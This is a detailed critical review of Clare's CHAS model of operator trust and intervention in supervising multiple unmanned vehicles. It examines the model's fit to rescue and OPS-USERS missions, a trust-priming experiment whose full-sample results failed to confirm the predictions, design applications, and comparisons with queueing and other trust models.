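The overload loop has a real effect on performance in this model, whereas in the faster OPS-USERS missions it could barely have changed the result. Clare's error figures imply that the medium group averaged roughly 310 driving actions on the model's scale and the high group roughly 650, which correspond to workloads of about 40% and 85%. Suppose each operator drove at a constant rate and the overload curve was the same as in CHAS. The equations then give these totals out of 17 victims:

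| Manual driving | Without overload | With overload |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| High | 14.0 | 12.4 |

Without overload, the high group would find about one more victim than the medium group, but this advantage disappears when overload is included, as it did in the experiment.

The reported time pressure fits this explanation, but overload is not the only possible cause. An operator can drive only one robot at a time, so extra driving may become less useful once the most neglected rooms have been searched. Clare could have produced equal results by making the curve for the value of driving level off sooner. Three groups are too few to tell whether operators were too busy to help or had little left to add. The workload scale also counts only driving, not the effort of watching 12 or 24 video feeds.

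### How much of the model carried over

Clare calls this fit a test of external validity, meaning whether the model works beyond the system it was designed for. The general structure carried over, since delayed trust and overload can be made to fit a second task, but the numerical values did not. For example, interventions are most sensitive to trust when it is near 45% in the rescue model, compared with 25% in the original CHAS. Both rescue versions were adjusted to the same data used to evaluate them, and Gao and colleagues say that a fit to one data set is not enough to validate a model.

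Each simulation covers a single trial for an average member of a group, so neither version of the model reproduces the rise in driving from trial to trial, which was the main quantitative evidence for a loss of trust. If trust accumulates as it does in the model, an operator's trust at the end of one trial should largely determine how much they drive at the start of the next. A harder test would have been to fit the model to the first trial and use it to predict the other two.

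No one measured trust, either. Both versions infer it from manual driving, which may be only weakly linked to trust. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that compared people's trust in automation with how much they depended on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low.

CHAS leaves out self-confidence, which matters especially here because rescue operators could switch to manual control, as Lee's plant operators could. Operators who got better at driving the robots might have driven more even if their trust in the planner stayed the same. The model can represent that change only as a loss of trust.

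Both versions also treat a pair of operators as one person. Clare gave the simulated operator 17 victims, half the total, which assumes that partners shared the work equally. In pairs that shared their robots, the two people's victim counts differed significantly more than in pairs that divided the robots between them (p = 0.036). Pairs that shared robots also talked to each other for an average of 178 seconds per trial, compared with 53 seconds for the other pairs.

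Gao and colleagues' 2014 model represents both partners but not trust. It treats each victim on camera as a customer in a queue, who leaves if no operator responds in time. The simulated numbers of victims found, missed and marked in the wrong place did not differ significantly from the real ones, so a model can match these counts without including trust. Trust may still play a role, because the model takes the timing of events from the experiment and does not explain why operators sent robots to unexplored places.

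The experiment provides even less evidence about replanning, because driving a robot by hand removes it from the planner's control, whereas replanning leaves the scheduler in charge. The thesis version's good fit to manual driving therefore cannot make up for the poor fit to replans in OPS-USERS.

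## The experiment that tested the model's predictions

The earlier fits adjusted the model to completed missions. Clare next used the model to predict the results of an experiment before running it. The new missions were much like the original 60, so Clare kept the settings fitted to the average of those missions and changed one setting at a time.

Forty-eight people, nearly all of them MIT students, each ran two missions after the same kind of training as before. The command centre sent new orders every five minutes. It first told participants to cover as much area as possible, then to search in the southern half of the map, then to track targets closely, and finally to destroy every hostile target. The rules forbade destroying anything in the first ten minutes.

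### Three attempts to change the operator

Clare tried to change the operators' initial trust, their expectations, and the time they took to notice how the search was going.

Clare used comments from people who had worked with the scheduler in an earlier experiment to influence operators' trust in it. After the tutorial, 16 operators read six favourable quotes (positive priming), 16 read six critical ones (negative priming), and 16 read no quotes. One person had praised the system as easy to use, while another had criticised the scheduler for making "some obviously poor decisions".

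To change operators' expectations, Clare added a plot that showed coverage so far as a blue line and a reference for comparison as a red line. Half of the operators saw a low red line that ended at 53.2% coverage, and the other half saw a high one that ended at 76.6%. Both groups were told in training that the red line was the average of previous users. The lines actually came from the low-coverage and high-coverage groups of the original missions, and the average across all of those missions was 61.7%.

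The third change was a delay in the blue line. Each operator had an up-to-date plot in one mission and a plot that lagged by 120 seconds in the other, in random order.

Every two minutes, operators used a small pop-up window to rate from 1 to 7 how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the scheduler. These ratings were the first direct measurements of quantities that Clare had inferred from search tasks and coverage.

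### How the changes became predictions

To predict the effect of the quotes, Clare looked up how satisfied the twelve people quoted had been with the scheduler's plans. The six who commented favourably had rated the plans 3.16 out of 5 on average and the six critics 2.16, compared with 2.82 for everyone in their experiment. Clare assumed that reading the quotes would change trust by the same percentages as these ratings differed from the overall average, up 12% or down 23%. This changed the simulated average operator's initial trust from 88% to 99% or 68%. The assumption is a strong one, because the people quoted had formed their opinions over two missions and the readers saw only a few sentences.

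The prediction for the red line is harder to defend. The fitted initial expectation was 4 cells per second for the low-coverage missions and 6.25 for the high-coverage ones, which is 56% higher. Clare assumed that the high line would raise the average operator's expectation by the same 56% and that the low line would leave it unchanged. The average operator's fitted expectation was already 9.8, so this assumption raised it to 15.3. But the high line initially climbs at only about five cells per second, so an operator who took it literally would have expected less than the simulated average operator.

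Clare assumed that operators would notice changes in the search after 10 seconds with the up-to-date plot and after 130 seconds with the delayed one. Clare warned in advance that the predicted difference in coverage was probably too small to be statistically significant.

All the numerical predictions concerned final coverage. Clare did not predict how many search tasks or replans each group would make, so the experiment tests the model's account of replanning only indirectly.

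### Predicted and actual coverage

| Condition | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Negative priming | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| No priming | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Positive priming | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| High line | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| Low line | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| Up-to-date plot | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Delayed plot | 63.1% | 65.1% |

None of the three changes had a significant effect on coverage across all operators. The p-values were 0.984 for the quotes, 0.961 for the line and 0.486 for the delay.

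With its settings unchanged, the model gave 62.7%, close to the actual average of 63.0% across all 96 missions. It was much worse at predicting the effects of the changes. Its seven predictions were off by an average of 2.9 percentage points, while using the original missions' 61.7% for every condition would have given an average error of 1.5 points.

The experiment was large enough to count against the model's main prediction. The model predicted that coverage would be 8.3 points higher after negative priming than after positive priming, but the actual difference was 0.5 points. The 95% margin of error on that difference is less than 7 points, even if each operator's two missions count as one observation, so the predicted difference is outside the 95% confidence interval.

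Operators also varied widely, with coverage in individual missions ranging from 39.6% to 85.0%. The best result is well above the roughly 76% that the simulated operator can reach. Sixteen missions fell below the obedient operator's 56.2%, which supports Clare's decision to let the simulated operator make the search worse.

### The quotes raised trust but did not lower it

| Average rating | Negative priming | No priming | Positive priming |
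|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the missions (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.44 | 6.19 |
| Trust during the missions (1–7) | 4.46 | 4.82 | 5.54 |
| Expected performance (1–7) | 5.27 | 5.40 | 5.96 |
| Perceived performance (1–7) | 4.80 | 5.16 | 5.33 |
| Perceived performance gap | 7.2% | 3.7% | 10.5% |

Before the missions, operators with positive priming trusted the scheduler significantly more than those with no priming (p = 0.010). Operators with negative priming did not trust it significantly less (p = 0.420). The pattern was the same during the missions. Clare suggests that the critical quotes may have been too weak, or that people will raise their trust because of what others report but lower it only after working with the automation themselves.

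The weak negative priming explains part of the model's failure. Positive priming raised trust before the missions by 14%, slightly more than Clare had assumed, but negative priming lowered it by only 6%, compared with the assumed 23%. If coverage changes in proportion to trust between the published predictions, these shifts would produce a difference of a little over four points between the two groups, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

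Positive priming with the quotes also raised expectations by 10% compared with no priming (p = 0.007), although the prediction had left expectations unchanged. In CHAS, higher trust reduces interventions and higher expectations increase them. The model has no link through which a good report about the scheduler would raise both trust and expectations.

At the end of the experiment, a 12-question trust survey showed no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.371). Clare concludes that the effect of priming does not last. That may be right, but the final survey used different questions from the earlier ratings, and the groups' average scores were still in the same order: 9.3 after negative priming, 14.1 after none and 15.3 after positive priming, on a scale from −28 to 44.

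### More wrongly destroyed targets

Negative priming was clearly associated with worse performance on one measure. In 14 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or destroyed a target when the rules forbade it. This happened in 11 of the 32 missions with negative priming and three of the other 64 (p = 0.001). The test treats every mission as independent, although as few as six people could have run those 11 missions.

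Clare thinks operators who distrusted the scheduler probably had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood the orders. In the fifth minute, they took an average of 19.8 seconds to answer a chat question, compared with 12.3 seconds after positive priming and 13.9 seconds after no priming. Clare considers it less likely that they broke the rules out of frustration or performed badly because of their low expectations.

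The evidence for this third explanation is mixed. In the eleventh minute, operators with negative priming were again slower than those with positive priming, but no slower than those with no priming, who made far fewer mistakes. Utilization did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.242).

CHAS could not have predicted the mistakes because its only measure of performance is coverage. In the model, lowering an overly trusting operator's trust improves mission performance and cannot worsen the choice of targets.

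### The high line discouraged people

The high red line was supposed to make operators expect more, perceive a larger performance gap, trust the scheduler less and intervene more. Instead, operators who saw it rated expected performance lower than those who saw the low line (5.36 versus 5.73, p = 0.032). They also thought the system was performing worse (p = 0.034). The perceived performance gap, trust and the number of interventions did not differ significantly.

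The groups differed most in how operators felt about their own work. After each mission, operators rated their confidence in their performance. The high-line group averaged 2.02 out of 5 and the low-line group 2.88 (p < 0.001). In written comments, 79% of the high-line group mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the low-line group. Some high-line operators tried to intervene more, but one gave up on the plot because the blue line was always below the red one. One operator in the low-line group admitted to having probably "slacked off".

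In CHAS, an operator who stays badly disappointed loses trust and intervenes more, and keeps doing so even when overload makes the extra interventions useless. The model does not allow for an operator who decides that more effort will not help, possibly because it leaves out self-confidence, which affected whether Lee's plant operators took manual control. A line that lowers operators' confidence in themselves may make them less willing to overrule the scheduler, even if they are unhappy with it.

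The lower expectations may have other causes. By chance, the low-line group included more people who often played computer games (p = 0.018), and frequent players gave higher ratings for both expected and perceived performance. Operators could also have read "how well you expect the system to be performing" as asking for a forecast, which would fall after a disappointing start, whereas expected performance in CHAS is closer to a standard that the vehicles ought to meet.

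Clare reran the model after the experiment with expectations only 13% higher for the high line, and the new predictions fell within one standard error of the results. This does little to support the original prediction. The 13% is the relative difference between the two groups' perceived performance gaps, 7.6% and 6.7%, which was far from significant (p = 0.753). Expectations were about 6% lower with the high line, so using the measured change would have meant lowering them in the model. A small enough change in expectations will also lead the model to predict almost no change in coverage, which is what the experiment found.

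### The delayed plot

Even with the plot delayed, operators could still see the state of the search from shading on the map, which showed where the vehicles had been. Only 11 of the 48 operators turned the shading off, all temporarily. Clare could not measure how quickly operators noticed a change, so the assumed delays of 10 and 130 seconds remain untested.

The average coverage was higher with the delay, the opposite of the prediction. Clare's test, which adjusted for a questionnaire score on how well people understand and control their own learning, found no significant effect. Judging by the reported averages and their spread, a plain comparison of each operator's two missions would give a p-value below 0.05, unless people who did well in one mission tended strongly to do badly in the other. The adjustment may explain the discrepancy, because some statistical software would then test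 the effect for an imaginary person with a score of zero, far below the actual range of 141 to 229, unless the analyst first subtracts the average score.

Operators did worse with targets when the plot was late. After receiving new intelligence, they correctly relabelled 52.6% of the unknown targets they had found, compared with 71.4% when the plot was up to date (p = 0.003). The vehicles tracked known targets 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.0%. Clare found no significant overall effect on tracking, but found significant declines in two of the six combinations of quotes and line, with eight people in each.

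Clare counts the results for targets as partial support for the prediction, but the prediction was about coverage, and CHAS does not simulate tracking or relabelling. It is also unclear whether the delay caused these results. Operators' logged actions and ratings did not differ significantly between the two plots, and the two missions had different chat messages and target positions. If one mission was used mostly with the delay, a difference between the missions would look like an effect of the plot.

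Clare defends the model's perception delay on other grounds. Without the delay, the simulation no longer reproduced the rises and falls in interventions seen in earlier experiments.

### The 18 gamers

The best result for the model comes from the 18 operators who played computer or video games at least once a week, whom Clare analysed separately from the other 30. The table shows how many people were in each group and their average number of mouse clicks per mission.

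| | Negative priming | No priming | Positive priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Gamers' clicks | 381 | 299 | 277 |
| Other operators | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Other operators' clicks | 348 | 368 | 343 |

Gamers covered 66.0% of the map after negative priming and 59.6% after positive priming. Coverage was 10% lower after positive priming (p = 0.086), close to the 12% the model had predicted. Gamers with negative priming also replanned more often (p = 0.015) and placed more search tasks (p = 0.036), and they tended to spend less time on each replan (p = 0.082). Their utilization was not significantly higher. Among the other 30 operators, priming changed reported trust but had no significant effect on behaviour or coverage.

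Clare makes a reasonable case for taking the result for gamers seriously. People who played video games more often tended to trust the scheduler more, and gamers began their missions with higher trust than the rest (p = 0.024). If they were inclined to overtrust it, they had more to gain from a warning. Gamers who received negative priming behaved much like the high performers in the original missions, intervening often and replanning quickly. As CHAS predicts, their trust was lower, they intervened more, and their coverage improved. Gamers also worked the interface faster, so they could intervene more without becoming overloaded.

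Clare also suggests that the critical quotes may have triggered a habit gamers learned from manipulating automated characters and vehicles in action games, and that operators without this habit might not respond.

However, Clare chose the subgroup after the experiment. Clare looked at gaming because it predicted utilization and because the two red-line groups had unequal numbers of gamers, and neither reason was related to the prediction about trust. The demographic survey and questionnaires covered about ten characteristics, including age, education, sleep and television viewing, and any of them could have defined a subgroup. Clare argues that looking at gamers alone removed some of the variation between people. But how often people played had almost no correlation with coverage (0.008), and results varied nearly as much within the gamer groups as within the full groups.

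The comparison also rests on only 11 people, and the test treats their 22 missions as independent. Even on that assumption, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −1 to +14 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no effect and with an effect well above the predicted 8.3 points. If each person's two missions were so alike that they counted as one observation, the p-value would rise to about 0.26. Clare reports a significant result (p = 0.046) for gamers who saw the low red line, but that comparison has only four people in each group.

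Clare notes that all the predictions fell within one standard error of the gamers' results. This test is easier to pass with a smaller group, because the standard error is larger. For negative priming, the prediction of 68.6% was 2.6 points too high, and the standard error was about 2.7. A prediction of 62.7% for both groups, which assumes that the quotes have no effect, would have missed each result by about 1.2 standard errors, so the data barely favour the model over that guess.

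A rough calculation from the full results suggests that operators who were not gamers averaged about 61.5% coverage after negative priming and 64% after positive priming, the opposite of the prediction. The difference is small and could easily be due to chance, but it is why the gamers' result disappears in the group as a whole.

The gamers' initial trust ratings are a further problem for the explanation through trust. Before the missions, gamers with positive priming rated their trust 22.8% higher than gamers with no priming and 19.1% higher than those with negative priming. Gamers who had read the critical quotes therefore trusted the scheduler about 3% more than those who had read nothing, yet they clicked far more often during the missions. If the quotes did change their behaviour, lower initial trust cannot be the whole reason.

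The quotes may have affected operators more directly, by suggesting how to do the job. One favourable quote came from an operator who "usually just accepted the plan", while a critic wrote about having to "trick" the scheduler into doing things. A reader could follow either example without changing their opinion of the scheduler. A passage that criticized the scheduler without describing what other operators did would have distinguished between the two explanations.

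The lack of an effect among the other operators is itself a problem for CHAS. Clare compared 15 of them who began with high trust to four who began with low trust and found no significant difference in search tasks, replans or coverage, though four people are too few to rule one out. In the model, the number of search tasks depends on trust alone, for gamers and everyone else, but the experiment found no sign of that link for 30 of the 48 operators.

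### The ratings as a test of the model's assumptions

The repeated ratings support several of the model's general assumptions. Operators' expectations stayed above their view of actual performance throughout the mission (p = 0.003). Ratings of actual performance fell over time (p < 0.001), and expectations fell less (p = 0.072). The perceived performance gap grew to about 10% by the end (p = 0.011), while trust declined (p < 0.001). Clare takes this as evidence that people adjust their expectations, but more slowly than they notice changes in performance, and that a growing gap reduces trust.

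The fitted settings do not match this pattern. The simulated average operator starts with a gap of 78%, which shrinks rapidly as expectations become more realistic, whereas the gap in the experiment started small and grew. A one-to-seven rating is not the same as a rate in cells per second, but the difference in scale does not explain why the gaps moved in opposite directions. Real operators probably did not begin with such high expectations, especially after fifteen minutes of practice.

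As a result, with the settings for the average operator, simulated trust falls from 88% to roughly 40% in the first six or seven minutes and then recovers to about 50%. Clare reports that the real trust ratings generally declined, from an average of 5.6 just before the missions to 4.9 during them.

Trust and the gap moved in opposite directions over time, but this does not show that one caused the other, since anything else that builds up during a mission could affect both. Comparing the priming groups does not support the idea that a larger gap goes with lower trust. Operators with positive priming had the largest average gap, 10.5%, and the highest trust, while those with no priming had the smallest gap and middling trust. The differences in the gap were not significant (p = 0.104).

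The operators' comments suggest that trust depended on more than coverage. Several wrote that they lost trust when the scheduler failed to assign a task or preferred a low-priority one. Others wrote that they lost it when a vehicle took an unexpected path. CHAS leaves out unassigned tasks because including them did not improve the fit to the original missions. But nobody had measured trust at the time, so the fit could not show whether unassigned tasks affected it.

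People also differed in how their trust changed. Asked afterward, 42% said it had fallen, 17% said it had risen, 17% said it had not changed, and 21% said it had both risen and fallen. CHAS can represent each of these people with different settings, but the simulated average operator matches only some of them.

The best support for the dynamic hypothesis in the ratings came when Clare sorted the missions by coverage and found that high performers had started with lower trust. But the priming experiment tests this idea better, because Clare assigned people to groups at random instead of grouping them by coverage. Operators with positive priming started with higher trust, but their coverage was only 1.3 points below that of operators with no priming. Low initial trust may therefore be a sign that an operator understands the search well, rather than a cause of better coverage.

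### From the thesis to the journal article

*Human Factors* published part of the experiment two years later as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015). The abstract covers only the quotes and does not mention the model's predictions, the red line or the delayed plot. It leads with the 10% difference among gamers and concludes that priming had a "substantial impact on system performance", without limiting that conclusion to gamers.

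The article itself is more complete on the main point. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015), an independent summary, reports that across all participants, performance did not differ significantly between the priming groups, and that the effect appeared only after the researchers examined gamers. It also says that negative priming lowered trust. The thesis data support this only compared with positive priming, since trust after negative priming was not significantly lower than with no priming.

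Clare also describes the result more favorably in the thesis's abstract than in its chapter on the experiment. The abstract says that the experiment "validated" the model's quantitative predictions and cites the gamers as evidence. In the chapter, Clare calls it a "major caveat" that the predictions were accurate only for gamers, and recommends repeating the analysis with a larger sample. Neither abstract mentions that priming had no significant effect on coverage in the full group of 48.

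## Using the model to choose interface and training changes

To use CHAS, a designer logs some missions on an existing system, including one with an obedient operator to show how fast the vehicles search unaided, and fits the model to the logs. They then give a new value to the setting that represents a planned change and rerun the simulation with everything else the same. The difference between the two runs is the predicted effect.

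The average operator places 2.9 search tasks every two minutes and so makes about 3.2 replans. If a clearer schedule comparison screen cut the time per replan from 6.5 seconds to 4.5, the high performers' average, this operator would save just over six seconds every two minutes, and utilization would fall by about five percentage points. Coverage would hardly change, because this operator is never overloaded and spare time has no benefit in CHAS. A real operator might use those seconds to look for neglected parts of the map.

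Clare tried the model on four design questions, starting from the average of the original 60 missions.

### How much trust is best

Clare first varied initial trust from 0 to 100% in one-point steps. Coverage was highest when initial trust was about 25 to 50%, a range that led operators to place an average of 3.5 to 5.5 search tasks every two minutes. Operators with less trust intervened so often that their utilization passed 70%, while those with more trust left the scheduler's search errors uncorrected.

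A trust level of 25 to 50% has no practical meaning outside the model, as Clare notes, but a designer could use the intervention rate to decide how often the software should prompt operators. Clare points out that operators in earlier experiments did best with prompts every 30 to 45 seconds, or 2.7 to 4 times in two minutes. Those prompts asked operators to look at a new schedule, however, so they should be compared with replans. At 1.1 replans per search task, the simulated optimum is 3.9 to 6.1 replans, which barely overlaps the experimental range.

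The optimum is also partly circular, because the high-coverage group supplied the top of the curve for the value of search tasks. That group averaged 4.42 search tasks and had a fitted initial trust of 26%, so the optimum is close to how its members already behaved.

CHAS cannot directly represent a prompt to search, because its simulated operator places more search tasks only when trust falls. A real prompt can make people act without changing their trust in the scheduler.

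### Workload limits

People differ in how much work they can handle, so Clare moved the overload threshold from 70% to 50% and then to 90%. The simulations suggested about 4.5 search tasks every two minutes for operators who become overloaded at 50%, and up to 6 for those who cope until 90%.

Clare observes that coverage improves little between these two rates and concludes that the system may tolerate operators of varying skill. In the equations, going from 4.5 to 6 search tasks adds only 0.05 cells per second, or about 0.4 percentage points of final coverage, and takes up another 12% of the operator's time. These figures suggest that even the most capable operators should stay near 4.5, but the curve is flat there because Clare capped the human contribution at two cells per second. In addition, none of the groups used to derive the curve averaged more than 4.42 search tasks. The model therefore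 cannot reliably predict how much coverage a sixth search task would add.

A designer may also want to limit how many operators become overloaded. As an example, Clare tested a rule that half of typical operators should never exceed 70% utilization, using Monte Carlo simulation with random draws like those in the 1,000 simulations of the original missions. Clare varied the initial amount of other work, the time per replan, the number of replans per search task and the midpoint of the curve for the value of search tasks. Clare repeated this with initial trust at 40, 60, 80 and 100%.

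Meeting the rule required initial trust of 80 to 100%, far above the 25 to 50% that gave the best coverage. In the predictions for the priming experiment, lowering initial trust from 88% to 68% raised coverage by about six percentage points. A designer would have to decide how much coverage to give up for a lighter workload. Clare adds that setting people's trust before a mission is very difficult and suggests looking for other ways to reach a suitable intervention rate.

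The random draws probably make long replans too common, which would overstate utilization. Each simulated operator keeps one time per replan for the whole mission, and it can be as long as 25 seconds, although no individual fit to the 60 missions had an average above 15 seconds. The draws are also independent, so they don't reflect any tendency for slow replanners to replan less often. However, Clare's plots can understate the share of operators who ever pass 70% utilization, because they show the spread at each moment and different operators may pass 70% at different times.

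### A different scheduler

The fourth question was about schedulers whose vehicles need time to agree on a plan after each intervention. Clare replaced the curve for the value of search tasks with one that rises at first, then falls when operators place tasks at a high rate. Coverage dropped sharply when initial trust was below 50%, because operators placed about 5.25 search tasks every two minutes and kept disrupting the vehicles.

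Below 30% trust, coverage stopped falling because overload in CHAS reduces all of the operator's contributions, including harmful ones. Clare acknowledges that a real overloaded operator could keep disrupting the vehicles. The new curve was a demonstration not based on data, so it suggests that the best level of trust depends on the scheduler but cannot be used to estimate by how much.

Clare also proposes using CHAS to evaluate a better search algorithm, but simulates only 10% changes and extreme values of the search speed. Under the coverage equation, a 10% faster automated search would raise final coverage from about 65% to 67.5% if operators keep adding 0.7 cells per second. A 24% faster search would add as much coverage as the average operator does.

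These figures hold only if operators help just as much after the improvement. A better algorithm would leave fewer neglected areas for them to find, so the gain would probably be smaller. A designer would need to run new missions with the new scheduler and redraw the curve to find out how much smaller.

### Where design effort would pay off

In Clare's tests of 10% changes to 21 settings, no change moved final coverage by more than 7%. The midpoint of the curve for the value of search tasks affected coverage most, followed by the automation's search speed. All the other settings, including initial trust, changed coverage by less than about 4%. Average utilization depended most on the initial amount of other work, then on the time per replan and the number of replans per search task.

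This suggests improving the search algorithm and making search tasks more useful before trying to change operator trust. For example, the map could highlight neglected areas, or the scheduler could include search tasks in the plan more often.

The case for speeding up the search algorithm is stronger than the case for lowering the curve's midpoint. A 10% faster automated search adds 0.29 cells per second both for an operator who places 2.9 search tasks every two minutes and for one who places 4.42. Lowering the midpoint by 10% adds about 0.5 cells per second for the first operator but just 0.03 for the second. The first operator gains more because they are on the steepest part of the curve, which was drawn through only three points.

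But a 10% change is much easier to make in some settings than in others. A page of favourable quotes raised reported trust by 14%, while a 10% faster search might require a new algorithm. The analysis doesn't account for this difference in difficulty, so a change with a small effect could still be the better choice if it is easy to make.

The ranking also depends on the baseline. The workload settings had almost no effect on coverage because simulated utilization averaged 41% and never passed 70%. In a busier mission, an operator might place 4.42 search tasks every two minutes and be busy 80% of the time. The faster comparison screen would then reduce utilization to about 72% and raise the overload factor from 0.7 to 0.96. If the workload stayed at that level throughout, final coverage would rise from about 71% to 75%. A designer should therefore repeat the analysis for the workload they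 expect.

### Turning a real change into a number

Before simulating a change, the designer has to decide which setting it affects and by how much. Clare had to guess this for the quotes and the red line, and neither had the assumed effect on operators.

An explanation of the schedule would be even harder to translate into the model, since CHAS has no setting for it and the designer would have to choose one of several interpretations. Clare recommends that schedulers explain their decisions, because operators often lost trust when they did not understand them. The coverage figures in this table come from Clare's predictions for the priming experiment, except for the last row, which follows from the model's equations.

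| Assumed effect of the explanation | Change in the model | Simulated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62.7% |
| Operators notice problems sooner | Perception delay from 150 to 10 seconds | 66.1% |
| Operators trust the scheduler more | Initial trust from 88% to 99% | 60.3% |
| Operators see its weaknesses and trust it less | Initial trust from 88% to 68% | 68.6% |
| Operators spend two more seconds on each replan | Time per replan from 6.5 to 8.5 seconds | About 62.7% |

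The model could predict that the same explanation raises coverage by six percentage points or lowers it by two, depending on an assumption the designer makes before running it.

A real change may also have several of these effects at once. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), showing operators high-level indicators reduced their workload, helped them react faster when changing a robot's level of autonomy, and increased trust in their own awareness of the situation. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) found that workload rose and trust fell when operators were physically separated. CHAS can simulate several changes at once, but the designer needs to know the size of each.

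A small pilot test could supply some of these numbers. Times and counts, such as seconds per replan, can go straight into the model, but ratings of trust or expectations cannot, because nobody has established how to convert points on a seven-point scale to the model's units. CHAS is therefore better suited to evaluating changes in how long actions take than changes in what operators believe. Clare limits its use to gradual changes to existing systems, since there would be no data for fitting the model to a radically new one.

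### What the model leaves out

According to Clare, CHAS excludes vehicle failures and losses, communication delays, the effects of low workload, the destruction of hostile targets and the details of the operator's interface.

CHAS represents an interface only through its effects on settings such as delays and time per action, which is awkward for a model meant to help design one. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which one operator supervises several search-and-rescue drones with help from a software adviser. The researchers first put the drones' alerts and the adviser's messages in separate tabs. Operators felt pressed to answer the many alerts and often missed important advice, so the researchers moved everything into one tab and used two colours. With only its existing settings, CHAS could not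 have predicted this problem.

A designer could represent the loss of a vehicle by lowering the search speed, but CHAS keeps that speed constant throughout a mission and does not represent the work of reorganizing the remaining vehicles. The designer could represent a communication delay by lengthening the time operators take to notice a change, but the simulated vehicles would still receive new orders immediately.

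Operators with too little to do can get bored and stop paying attention, but CHAS treats low workload as harmless. Its overload factor is even slightly higher at 0% utilization than at 70%. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a plan for one remote operator to supervise up to six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes on each ship every hour. It warns of both boredom during long periods of monitoring and overload from supervising several ships, but a designer could use CHAS to predict only the overload.

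For OPS-USERS, the most serious omission is wrong strikes, which Clare did not model. An early version of CHAS used the area covered to estimate how many targets operators found, with an R² of 0.60. In the priming experiment, wrong strikes were much more common among operators who had read the critical quotes, the group for which the model predicted the best coverage. A designer would therefore need to set a separate limit on wrong strikes and test it with people.

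The model also assumes that the scheduler is imperfect and that the operator understands the situation from the start and sets goals for the vehicles without steering them. Clare says the model would not suit manual control of robots, although the rescue version was fitted to manual control.

Clare also cautions that people may behave differently when real vehicles and lives are at stake. Records from real operations could help. For example, *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reanalysed past test flights of an automated aircraft to see how the trust of the people involved changed. Those flights involved a single aircraft, so they offer little evidence about how operators divide their attention among several vehicles.

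### Lowering trust or giving accurate information

*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* suggests priming operators during training, and regularly during missions, to prevent overtrust. Priming would be cheap and would not require changing the scheduler. If operators trust the scheduler too much, a warning might make them check its work more often.

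But lower trust is not necessarily better calibrated. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that in research on automation, trust counts as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In the priming experiment, the choice of quotes caused the difference in trust, not any difference in the scheduler.

General distrust also doesn't help operators decide where to look. A more accurate briefing would explain that the scheduler divides up tasks well but can leave remote areas unsearched, and would tell operators to check the map for those areas. Operators could then create more useful search tasks without doubting the rest of the schedule. Clare did not test such a briefing, so its advantage is only plausible. CHAS cannot compare it with a general warning, because the model represents trust as a single number and gives every search task the same value wherever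 the operator places it.

A test of the two briefings would need to measure performance as well as trust, because a trust score means little on its own. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), for example, average trust was highest in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where only a third of tasks succeeded, though the people in that study were simulated too.

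*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a more informative method, recording operators' decisions before and after they see the software's advice. Comparing the two shows whether operators correct mistakes or abandon correct judgements. An OPS-USERS experiment could similarly check whether operators accept good schedules, reject poor ones and place search tasks in areas the vehicles have neglected.

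Another option is to suggest specific actions to operators without trying to change their trust. Barr and colleagues built an adviser that learns from a small number of recorded missions. They simulated many variations of what the operators did, then trained a model to predict the long-term effect of each possible action. During a mission, the adviser recommends the actions with the best predicted results, and the operator is free to ignore them. The adviser significantly improved performance in tests with people. A similar adviser in OPS-USERS could suggest a search task in a neglected bay, but operators would then have to judge how far to trust the adviser as well as the scheduler.

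## How other computational models represent trust and intervention

CHAS calculates trust and uses it to predict how often an operator steps in. Some other models leave trust out and treat the operator as working through a queue of tasks. Others estimate an individual operator's trust from events during the mission.

*Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) divides trust models into offline and online ones. An offline model, such as CHAS, uses only settings chosen before the mission, so a designer can use it to compare designs. An online model also uses data collected during the mission, so software could use it to adapt to the operator. Their accuracy is hard to compare because an online model can correct its estimate each time the operator acts, while an offline model must predict the whole mission from its starting values.

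### The operator as a server in a queue

Discrete event simulation represents a system as a series of separate events. Nehme used this method in a 2009 MIT thesis to model one operator supervising several unmanned vehicles. Like CHAS, the model was meant to let designers try out changes without running an experiment each time.

*Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a report for Australia's defence science agency, describes models in which events join a queue and the operator deals with them one at a time. Events can come from the vehicles, the surroundings or the operator. For example, a vehicle may detect an object that needs identifying, the weather may change, or the operator may decide to alter a plan. The program draws arrival times and task durations from probability distributions. It picks the next task by a rule, such as oldest first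 or most urgent first.

A queueing model includes the time tasks wait for the operator, which utilization in CHAS leaves out. For example, if a chat message takes ten seconds to answer and a target that needs identifying arrives four seconds after the message, the target waits six seconds.

In Nehme's model, the operator takes longer to notice that a vehicle needs attention when utilization is too high or too low. Boredom therefore impairs performance in this model, but not in CHAS. Wang and Kosowski report that a queueing model overestimated operators' performance until it accounted for workload.

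Nehme's model has no variable for trust. The modeller instead chooses a distribution for how often the operator steps in unprompted. Simulated interventions occur at discrete, random moments that do not depend on how badly the search is going. Nehme acknowledged that omitting both trust and the interactions between the model's inputs was a limitation.

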